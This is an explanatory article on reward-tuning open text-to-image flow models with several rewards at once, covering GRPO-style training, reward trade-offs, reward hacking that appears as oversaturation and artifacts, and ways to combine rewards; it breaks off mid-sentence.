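# Tuning image generators on several rewards at once, and whether the gains hold on unfamiliar prompts

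## How an image generator is tuned on rewards

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images to produce a base model. Base models draw well but follow instructions loosely. A request for four giraffes may produce three, and the lettering on a shop sign is often misspelled. To correct such errors, developers now routinely add a stage called reward-tuning. A program or a second neural network gives each generated image a numerical score, the reward, and training adjusts the model until its images score higher.

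Developers usually want a picture to have the right objects, legible text and an appealing look, and there is a separate reward for each. One model may not be able to improve on all of them together, and the gains may not carry over to prompts unlike the ones in training. Most of the published evidence comes from Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Black Forest Labs' FLUX. Anyone can download these models, so outside researchers can tune them and publish the details.

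### From noise to a picture

Both are flow models, close relatives of the older diffusion models. Either kind starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out the flow version, and their paper is the starting point for much of the later work on reward-tuning. Take a training image x_0 and a sample of pure noise x_1 of the same size, and blend them:

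x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

At t = 0 the blend is the clean image and at t = 1 it is all noise. (Some papers run t the other way.) The network receives the blend, t and the caption, and learns to output the velocity, v = x_1 − x_0, which points from the image towards the noise.

To see how this works backwards, suppose a single clean value is 0.2 and the noise value is 1.0. Halfway between them, the blend is 0.6 and the velocity is 0.8. Going back half the distance gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, the clean value. One step is enough here because the velocity is exact. The network's output, however, is an average over all the images that could have produced the same noisy blend, so one large step gives a blurry image. Generation therefore takes many short steps, with a new velocity estimate at each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 by default. The early steps settle the layout and the late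 ones fill in detail. All the steps work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

Diffusion models usually add a little randomness at every step. The standard flow sampler adds none after the starting noise, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture, which complicates reward-tuning.

Most generators also use classifier-free guidance, a trick for making the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

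v = v_empty + s × (v_prompt − v_empty)

Here s is the guidance scale. If the network outputs 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a scale of 1 gives 0.6 and a scale of 4 gives 0.9. Guidance is set at generation time, needs no further training, and affects how people judge the images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) found that users choosing between images from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL usually preferred those made at a scale of 9 to those made at a scale of 3. A base model's scores therefore depend partly on the guidance scale used.

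### Rewards that check a rule

A rule-based reward checks whether an image meets a requirement that the prompt states explicitly. The best-known source of such checks is the benchmark GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). It has 553 short prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of a brown giraffe". They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting from two to four, colour, relative position, and two objects in different colours. The objects come from 80 everyday classes in COCO, a dataset of photographs.

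GenEval marks each image as either right or wrong, using an object detector that outlines each object it finds. To check the number of objects, it counts the detections with a confidence above 0.9. To check position, it compares the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes. To check colour, it cuts the object out, paints the background grey and uses another network, CLIP, to pick one of eleven colour names.

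For training, Liu and colleagues used a graded version. The counting reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_ref is the number of objects in the prompt and N_gen the number the detector finds. Three giraffes where the prompt asked for four give 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The formula has no floor, so nine giraffes would give −0.25.

The rewards for position and colour give partial credit. An image with the correct object count gets part of the reward, and it gets the rest only if the position or colour is also right. Suppose the partial credit is 0.5 and the prompt asks for a bench to the left of a bear. An image with one bench and one bear scores 1 if the bench is to the left of the bear and 0.5 if it is not.

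For text, the training prompts ask for a sign with certain words on it. (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 20,000 of these for training and another 1,000 for testing.) A text-reading program reads the generated sign, and the reward is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rendered text into the requested text. N_ref is the number of characters requested. If the prompt asks for COFFEE and the sign reads COFEE, the fix takes one insertion, so the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For this word, six or more edits give a reward of zero. The test score uses the same formula and is called OCR accuracy.

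### Rewards that predict a human verdict

Nobody has a formula for how good a picture looks, so researchers collect human judgements and train a network to predict them. Its prediction is called a model-based reward. Many of these networks start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. CLIP turns an image and a text into separate lists of numbers, which are similar when the text fits the image.

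PickScore turns human preferences into numerical scores. Its network gives two images the scores s_1 and s_2, and the predicted probability that a person prefers image 1 is exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)). Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities match people's choices. If two images for the same prompt score one point apart, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is about 73%.

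The model-based scores that come up most often are these:

- PickScore predicts which of two images the person who typed the prompt would pick. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 examples from a public web app, where users wrote their own prompts and chose between the results.
- HPSv2.1 predicts the choices of hired annotators. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP for the original version on 645,090 comparisons, the training share of a collection of 798,090. Version 2.1 is a later release trained on "higher quality datasets", according to PyPI's *HPS v2* (2024), the download page for the software.
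- ImageReward also predicts annotators' rankings, in this case from about 137,000 comparisons on real users' prompts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had the annotators rate each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking it.
- CLIPScore measures the match between image and text, and involves no human ratings of images at all. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, take the cosine similarity of CLIP's two lists, set negative values to zero and multiply by 2.5. They built it to grade captions for a given picture. People who work on image generators use it the other way round.
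- Aesthetic Score predicts how beautiful people would rate an image, without reference to the prompt. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, fitted a simple linear model on top of CLIP. The ratings came from three collections, one of them made up of 250,000 photographs from the contest site dpchallenge.com.
- UnifiedReward predicts human preferences across several kinds of task. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, fine-tuned a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) on roughly 236,000 samples, covering both images and video.
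- DeQA predicts the average rating people would give for technical quality, meaning things like blur and distortion, again without the prompt. You, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, trained it on rated photographs, some with artificial damage, and on no AI-generated images.

Any of these scores can serve as a training reward or as a held-out metric, which researchers keep out of training and use only for evaluation. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained on PickScore and held out Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They computed the held-out scores on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts that researchers now commonly use to check general quality after tuning.

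### One training step

Much of the recent work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method developed for training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same prompt.

A training step begins with a prompt and a group of images that the current model generates for it. Liu and colleagues use 24 images per prompt. Different starting noise gives different images, but GRPO also requires the probability of each denoising move. Flow models normally denoise without randomness, so only one move is possible at each step and the sampler doesn't provide this probability in a usable form. Liu and colleagues therefore remove slightly more of the estimated noise at each step than usual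 and then add fresh random noise. The two amounts offset each other, so the overall distribution of half-finished images stays the same at every t. Each move is now a random draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, which makes its probability easy to compute. Adding too little noise slows learning, while adding too much ruins the images, so the reward drops to zero and training fails.

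To save time, Liu and colleagues generate training images in 10 steps, instead of the 40 used after training. The 10-step images show colour drift and blurred detail, but this matters less because GRPO only compares images within a group, all of which are generated in 10 steps. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

Next comes the scoring. Say the prompt asks for four giraffes and, to keep the arithmetic short, the group has just four images. The advantage of each image is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

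A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward here is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.27.

| Image | Giraffes | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | +0.31 | +1.15 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | −0.44 | −1.61 |

Images B and C are wrong, yet they get a small positive advantage because they score above the average. Later in training, the four images might show 4, 4, 4 and 3 giraffes. The three correct images then get +0.58 each and the one with three giraffes gets −1.73, so training now strongly discourages the same mistake it mildly encouraged before. If all four images score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

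That last point affects the choice of training prompts. Before tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got 98% of GenEval's single-object images right but only 24% of its position images. Liu and colleagues therefore used no single-object prompts and gave position prompts the largest share.

Training then changes the network's weights to make the denoising moves that produced A, B and C more probable and those that produced D less probable, in proportion to the advantages. Only the finished image receives a reward, so every move that led to it gets the same advantage, whether or not that move affected the giraffes. Clipping keeps each update small. Once the ratio of a move's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1 in the favoured direction, changing the probability further brings no gain. The model then generates new groups of images for new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

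Most set-ups also add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the tuned model moves away from the base model. In a flow model, the penalty is the squared difference between the velocities the two models output for the same noisy image, times a factor that depends on the step. A coefficient, β, sets its strength. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.04 for the GenEval and text rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. The penalty is the main defence they offer against the reward rising while the pictures get worse.

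### Where the method came from, and why one reward is rarely enough

Research on this kind of reward-tuning began to grow quickly in 2023. Xu and colleagues published ImageReward together with reward feedback learning, which passes the score's gradient back through the reward network and into the generator. They applied it at a randomly chosen late step, because in their tests image quality could be judged only after about 30 of 40 steps. The method needs a reward with a usable gradient, which excludes rewards such as a count of the giraffes in an image. DDPO, published the same year by Kevin Black and colleagues, avoids this limit by treating denoising as a chain of decisions and applying reinforcement learning, which needs only the final score. According to Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, DDPO's prompt sets contained at most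 398 prompts. Their own team, mostly at Pinterest, used up to 1.5 million prompts for human preference, and also trained a single model jointly on preference, object composition and diversity of skin tone. In 2025 *Flow-GRPO* brought online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps learning from its own newest images, to flow models. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval from 63% to 95%. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of research since the middle of 2025.

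Developers combine rewards because each one covers so little. The counting reward gives full marks to four giraffes however badly they are drawn. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, by contrast, often chose a more attractive image than plain CLIP did, sometimes one less faithful to the prompt. Tuning on one reward alone can harm qualities that reward doesn't measure, and developers hope a second reward will cover them. The technical report for *JoyAI-Image* (2026), an image model tuned with the *Flow-GRPO* method, gives this reason for pairing an aesthetic reward with one for match to the prompt, and calls the combination "a more balanced optimization target".

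The simplest way to combine rewards is to average them. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) uses several rewards, including a text-reading reward based on edit distance and the object-detector reward from *Flow-GRPO*. It scales each reward to run from 0 to 1 and takes the mean as the image's final reward. Each training batch had 32 prompts with 16 images per prompt, and training ran for 600 steps. An average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and it discards the individual scores. With two rewards, an image that scores 1 on objects and 0.4 on text gets 0.7, and so does an image that scores 0.7 on both.

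## Why one criterion falls when another rises

Tuning a model on one reward often lowers its other scores. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, tested three specialist models, meaning generators tuned on one reward only. All three are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with *Flow-GRPO*. The first column of scores is for the base model with classifier-free guidance. (The CLIPScore values appear to leave out the usual factor of 2.5.)

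| Score | Base | Tuned on GenEval | Tuned on text | Tuned on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.51 | 22.41 | 23.50 |
| CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.280 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.280 | 0.316 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.36 | 5.32 | 5.32 | 5.90 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
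| UnifiedReward | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.37 |

Tuning on PickScore raised the PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50 but lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.54. Tuning on GenEval lowered HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.274. Of the 21 scores that were not a model's own reward, five fell, and only the drop in GenEval is large. The HPSv2.1 loss is small next to the 0.037 gain from tuning on PickScore, and the table has no error bars, so the loss may be noise.

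A loss like the one in GenEval can have three causes. The two criteria may conflict, so that no model could do better on one without doing worse on the other, and developers have to choose how to balance them. The cause may instead be reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to stand for gets worse, and the remedy is a better reward. Or a model that is better on both criteria may exist but training failed to find it, in which case the remedy is better training.

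### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates. Here are four invented models, scored out of 100.

| Invented model | Correct text | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 70 |
| Q | 75 | 80 |
| R | 90 | 60 |
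| S | 60 | 90 |

Model Q dominates model P. None of Q, R and S dominates another, so they form the frontier if these four are the only models anyone could build. Suppose P is the base model and tuning on text produces R, which raises the text score by 20 points and lowers appeal by 10. Text and appeal conflict for a developer who needs a text score of 90, but a developer who would accept 75 could have had Q, which scores higher than the base model on both.

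Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, apply the same definitions to the images a model can make for one prompt. They point out that rewards conflict mainly near the frontier, while further below it several can rise together.

Nobody has a full list of the results that real models can achieve, so failed attempts to beat a result can't prove that it lies on the frontier, however many there are. Finding a single better model does prove that the result lies below it.

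### What would tell the causes apart

To show that a drop in one score is a training failure, someone has to produce a better model. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on five rewards together that beat the PickScore specialist on all eight scores, with 0.94 on GenEval and 23.80 on PickScore. They used a different training method and no guidance, but the model still shows that the specialist's drop on GenEval was avoidable. "Failure" is a slightly harsh word, since training on PickScore alone includes no reward for correct object counts.

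Human ratings can help distinguish reward hacking from a real conflict between criteria. If the reward rises but people find the images worse in the respect it was meant to measure, the reward is a poor proxy. If the criteria really conflict, people would agree that the rewarded quality had improved but object to the loss of something else. Held-out metrics are cheaper than human ratings, but they help only if they don't share the reward's flaws.

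A real conflict between two criteria is clearest when their meanings contradict each other. *ParetoSlider* (2026), for example, tunes a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for both photorealism and sketch style. The more a picture looks like a pencil sketch, the less it looks like a photograph, and no training method will change that. Most pairs of criteria, such as correct counts and visual appeal, don't contradict each other in this way, so a conflict between them has to be established gradually, by finding the same trade-off across different methods, weights and training lengths.

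In one experiment, Ba and colleagues tuned a generator on CLIP's image–text match alone. After 400 steps, CLIP's score had risen by 7.3%, and that of ICT, another model they count as measuring the match to the prompt, by 6.2%. Two preference scores had fallen, HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Ba and colleagues take this as a sign of "intrinsic conflicts among rewards", but the run can't establish that, because they did nothing to keep the preference scores up.

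Reward hacking is also possible. Ba and colleagues checked how often each score picks the image that people prefer. CLIP did so 60% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS, 88% for HP and 50% for guessing. But ICT also rose, even though it was not part of the training, which suggests that the match to the prompt did improve. To separate the causes, one would need people to judge the images and a second run that rewarded both kinds of score.

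### One model under four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of different rewards on the same model. They used Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that builds an image one token at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence, instead of removing noise. They trained it with four rewards:

- HPS, the human preference score
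- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps. The detector and ORM runs steadily improved on their own rewards, while human preference, Aesthetic Score and DeQA declined. In the HPS run, HPS and Aesthetic Score rose, but object correctness and the match to the prompt dropped, and the run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (a measure of prompt match) did not rise consistently in any of the runs. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

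The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPS training led to vivid, oversaturated colours. The detector and ORM runs produced simple, less varied scenes with the objects in the middle. Images from the combined run were still oversaturated.

Under all four rewards, the generated images contained what Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why none of the rewards had prevented these artifacts, they collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt and had one clean image and one that human annotators had marked as containing artifacts. A good reward should score the clean image higher. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half.

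| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing would usually be right on 43% to 57% of the 202 pairs. HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than guessing on this test, and Aesthetic Score is slightly worse. DeQA was trained only on photographs, which makes its result less surprising.

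The detector and ORM have a similar accuracy to HPS, but in their case it is because they gave most pairs the same score. A detector that finds a tennis racket gives the image full marks whether or not the frame is bent. In the 59 pairs where the detector's scores differed, the clean image scored higher 46 times. During training, a tie at least doesn't push the model in the wrong direction. HPS always scores one of the two images higher, and in this test it was the damaged one nearly half the time.

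ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and compute the reward from the probabilities of its two possible answers:

r = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

Hong and colleagues improved the question put to the model without changing its weights. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question based on the mistakes it led to and kept the wordings that worked best. The final version lists things to look for, such as blending errors and odd lighting, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. About 200 example images were enough. The researchers built their score for this kind of fault, so its lead over the general-purpose scores is unsurprising.

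They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four set-ups, and to an existing recipe called T2I-R1 that already combines four rewards. For testing they used WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The total, WiScore, is 0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic. These are some of the results for the larger Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters:

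| Training reward | WiScore | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.4685 | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4514 | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4689 | 0.4445 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.5161 | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.4881 | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.5225 | 0.4775 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 |

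Training on HPS alone made the images prettier but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, and the model's total rating fell. Training on HPS and the detector together gave higher ratings on all three criteria than training on either one alone. So improving the images' appearance did not require the losses in realism and faithfulness seen with HPS alone.

In the smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, however, tuning on HPS alone raised all three ratings, and WiScore rose from 0.2783 to 0.3587. A weak model may have so much room to improve that even a badly flawed reward helps on balance.

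ArtifactReward raised both realism and WiScore in all ten comparisons (five set-ups, two model sizes). It also lowered the aesthetic rating in every set-up that included HPS, which Hong and colleagues regard as an expected result of less garish colour. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS and the detector, realism rose by 0.077, the aesthetic rating fell by 0.088 and consistency barely changed. WiScore rose only because it gives realism twice the weight of aesthetics. GPT-4o did all the rating on WISE, so it is still unclear whether people would prefer the less colourful pictures.

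### How training can magnify a flaw in the reward

An imperfect reward does not ruin a model immediately. Several groups have looked for the part of training that turns small errors into large ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame the way GRPO computes the advantage. Similar images generated for the same prompt get nearly equal preference scores. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny when the scores are so close. Suppose four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four images scoring 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 get the same advantages, though the differences between them are a hundred times larger. The scores in the first group may differ only because of noise or a slight bias towards bright colours, yet they affect training just as strongly. Wang and colleagues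 call this an illusory advantage.

When FLUX.1-dev was tuned with HPSv2, a preference score, the reward kept rising, but the images began to collapse into severe oversaturation around step 160. With UnifiedReward, another preference score, the images darkened unnaturally, but more gradually. HPSv2's scores are more tightly bunched than UnifiedReward's, so the earlier collapse under HPSv2 fits the explanation.

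In the HPSv2 run, the tuned model's GenEval score fell from 62.9 to 59.3, with the largest drop in counting. PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score all rose slightly, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who checked only those three held-out metrics.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, supports this mechanism mathematically. It proves that dividing by the spread puts a lower bound on the error of each prompt's estimated update, and that this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

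How far this explanation applies to an image generator depends on its training code. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the *Flow-GRPO* implementation subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. A group whose rewards are close together then gets small advantages, as it should. *Pref-GRPO* gives the formula with the group's own standard deviation. If a run used the batch-wide version, this explanation for its collapse is much weaker.

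*Pref-GRPO* replaces raw scores with pairwise comparisons. A judge model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. If the judge is consistent, the best image gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons, which raised scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remedy's success partly to the wider spread of these win rates. That can't be the whole reason, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the spread. Eight almost identical images, once ranked, get the same advantages as eight very different ones. A likelier benefit is that win rates are capped, so a garish image that wins every comparison with an extreme score gets no more than one that wins them all narrowly.

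A control experiment helps to separate the effects. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary UnifiedReward scores, turned them into win rates and trained on those. The drift towards darkness largely went away, judging by the example images, so the form of the reward does matter for stability. The gain on their benchmark, UniGenBench, was small:

| Reward used to tune FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
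|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Raw scores and the full method differ by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. The switch to win rates accounts for 0.70 of those points, and the other 5.14 came with the new judge.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *GRPO-Guard*, based on clipping, which limits how far one update can usefully change a move's probability. In a flow model, the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability contains a term that is never positive, so the ratio tends to be below 1. As a result, moves that led to good scores seldom reach the upper limit and training keeps reinforcing them for too long, while moves that led to bad scores reach the lower limit early.

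*GRPO-Guard* recentres the ratio at every denoising step and evens out the size of the updates across steps. With these changes, the model reached a training reward comparable to *Flow-GRPO*'s, and a separate measure of quality stayed stable, whereas it kept falling under plain *Flow-GRPO*. Both runs used the same reward and reached similar scores, so at least part of the decline came from the training procedure. Reward hacking and training failure are therefore not sharply distinct, because the procedure affects how far the model exploits the flaw in the reward.

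Ba and colleagues offer another explanation, for methods that pass the reward's gradient back into the generator. These methods push every image towards the same high score, but the highest score an image can reach without exploiting the reward's errors varies from prompt to prompt. Once the images for a prompt are near that limit, the score can rise further only by exploiting those errors.

### Whether more rewards cure hacking

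If each reward has different flaws, combining several might leave fewer to exploit. *MammothModa2* (2025), ByteDance's technical report on a model that interprets and generates images, presents evidence for this. The team used the *DiffusionNFT* method to tune the model on a text-reading reward alone, on HPSv3 (a later human preference score) alone, and on a weighted mix. The mix included those two rewards, an aesthetic score, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model's rating of how well the image matched the prompt, and another rating for image edits.

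In a test picture of an ambulance with lettering on its side, tuning on the text reward alone soon made the words legible, but by steps 80 to 100 the panel that carried them had swollen unrealistically and distorted the whole composition. Tuning on HPSv3 alone led to pictures overloaded with detail. With the mix of rewards, the ambulance kept its shape and the words stayed clear and correctly spelled. The report concludes that hybrid rewards "effectively mitigate reward hacking".

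Hong and colleagues say that combining rewards mitigates hacking "only partially". *MammothModa2* is more optimistic in tone, but the two statements are compatible if taken literally. Both teams found that a combination did less damage than a single reward, and neither says that it removes the problem. The evidence in *MammothModa2* is too thin to support its more optimistic tone. It consists of example images and training curves from about 200 steps, with no test for bent objects or merged limbs, and a small KL penalty also restrained the model. Hong and colleagues trained for some 3,000 steps and looked specifically for such faults. Step counts from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable, though, and the single-reward runs in *MammothModa2* went wrong within 100 steps, so the combination did prevent a failure that would otherwise have occurred in that time.

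The choice of rewards probably explains more of the difference than their number. The swollen panel makes the ambulance ugly and implausible, and several scores in the mix could penalise that. Neither HPS nor an object detector reliably scores a bent racket lower than a straight one. ArtifactReward is only one more reward, but it improved realism because it covers a fault the others miss. The *Pref-GRPO* experiments fit this pattern too. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised the GenEval score from 59.3 to 64.9, above the untuned model's score, because CLIP measures the match to the prompt. The oversaturation became milder but did not disappear.

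Tuning on more rewards can produce images that people like less. In a study by Ba and colleagues, ten annotators compared images from the team's own method with those from several alternatives, using 300 prompts. They preferred the team's images in 61% of comparisons with a model tuned on HP alone, 76% with the untuned model, and 80% with a model tuned on a weighted sum of HP, ICT, HPS and CLIP. The annotators did not compare the alternatives with each other, but these rates suggest indirectly that the four-reward model was no better than the untuned one, and worse than the model tuned only on HP, the score that agreed best with human preferences.

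## Why adding the rewards together can fail, and how to balance them

Training on a weighted sum of rewards can go wrong even when every reward is sound, because the model learns only from the total and not from the separate scores. Several research groups now keep the rewards separate until later in the training step, which helps, though not always for the reasons they give.

### What a sum hides

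Rewards come on different scales. The specialist model tuned on PickScore gained 1.16 points on it, which is a lot for that score. The counting reward drops by 0.25 if one of four giraffes is missing. In a plain sum, the PickScore gain outweighs the missing giraffe almost five to one. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng and colleagues divide PickScore by 26 so that it lies between 0 and 1, like their other rewards. The same gain is then worth about 0.045, and the missing giraffe outweighs it more than five to one. This weighting is a side effect of dividing by 26, not a decision that counting should matter more than looks. A reward's influence on training depends on how much it varies between images for the same prompt, and putting every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't equalise that variation.

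GRPO then turns the total into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can erase more information. For example, each group below has two images, with one pass/fail reward for objects and another for text. Image 1 fails on both in each group. Image 2 gets only the objects right in group A, but gets both the objects and the text right in group B.

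| Group | Totals for images 1 and 2 | Advantages from the total | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| B | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

Normalising the total gives the same advantages in both groups, so training rewards a half-right image as strongly as a fully right one. Normalising each reward separately and adding afterwards keeps the difference. (In group A both images fail on text, so the text reward adds zero.)

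This is the argument for GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), a 2026 method by Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues. *DeepGen 1.0* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that rescales the summed advantages once more, across the whole batch of prompts. Rescaling them within each group would turn −2 and +2 back into −1 and +1.

The argument assumes that the code divides by the group's own standard deviation. The *Flow-GRPO* code reportedly divides by that of the whole batch, which avoids this form of the problem. Group A's −0.5 and +0.5 and group B's −1 and +1 are then divided by the same number, so the fully right image keeps its larger advantage, but the difference in scales remains.

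However, separate normalisation can let a negligible difference in one reward cancel a meaningful difference in another. Suppose image 1 spells the text correctly and has a preference score of 0.280, while image 2 misspells it and scores 0.282. The preference scores are practically equal, but normalisation stretches them to −1 and +1, which is the illusory advantage described in *Pref-GRPO*. The normalised text rewards are +1 and −1. With equal weights, the two rewards cancel and both images get an advantage of zero, so training doesn't favour the correct spelling.

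Some of the training signal is also lost because many images are informative about only some of the rewards. *MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these specialist samples. A picture of a cat doesn't help the model learn to spell, and a picture with perfect lettering may look no better than average. If an image has an advantage of +2 on text and 0 on four other rewards, its average advantage is 0.4, which a little noise in the other four can cancel.

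To see how this affects training, Zhao and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each of five rewards. A gradient is the direction in which to change the network's weights to improve a reward fastest. They then measured the cosine between each gradient and the average of all five, which is +1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The average gradient pointed away from at least one reward in four of the five batches they measured (80%), and the worst-off reward had a mean cosine of −0.13. With so few batches, the 80% is only a rough estimate.

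### DiffusionNFT: learning from finished images

*MARBLE* builds on *DiffusionNFT*, which trains only on the finished images, treating some as examples to imitate and others as examples to avoid. *Flow-GRPO* has a different training objective, which makes individual denoising steps more or less probable.

Take an image that the model has just made, blend it with fresh noise, and ask the network for the velocity, as in ordinary training. The image and the noise are both known, so the correct velocity v is known too. Let v_old be the answer of the model that made the image and v_θ the answer of the model in training. The loss is

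L = r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

with v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ

Here β is a positive constant (not the KL coefficient of the same name), and r runs from 0 for a bad image to 1 for a good one. *MARBLE* uses r = 1/2 + A / (2 A_max), where A is the advantage and A_max is a cap, set to 5.

The formula becomes clearer when multiplied out. Write d = v_θ − v_old for the change in the network's answer, and e = v − v_old for the change that would make it reproduce this image. Then

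L = β² ‖d‖² + ‖e‖² − 2β (2r − 1) d·e

and for a single image the loss is smallest at d = (2r − 1) e / β. Suppose β is 1, the old answer is 0.8 and the image's velocity is 1.0. A perfect image (r = 1) pulls the answer to 1.0. An average one (r = 0.5) leaves it at 0.8, and a bad one (r = 0) pushes it to 0.6, equally far in the other direction.

The method doesn't need the probability of a denoising step, so it works with any sampler. Zheng and colleagues report that it reached a GenEval score of 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while *Flow-GRPO* needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. When they removed the part of the loss that pushes the model away from bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once.

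To train one model on five rewards, they used a schedule of stages:

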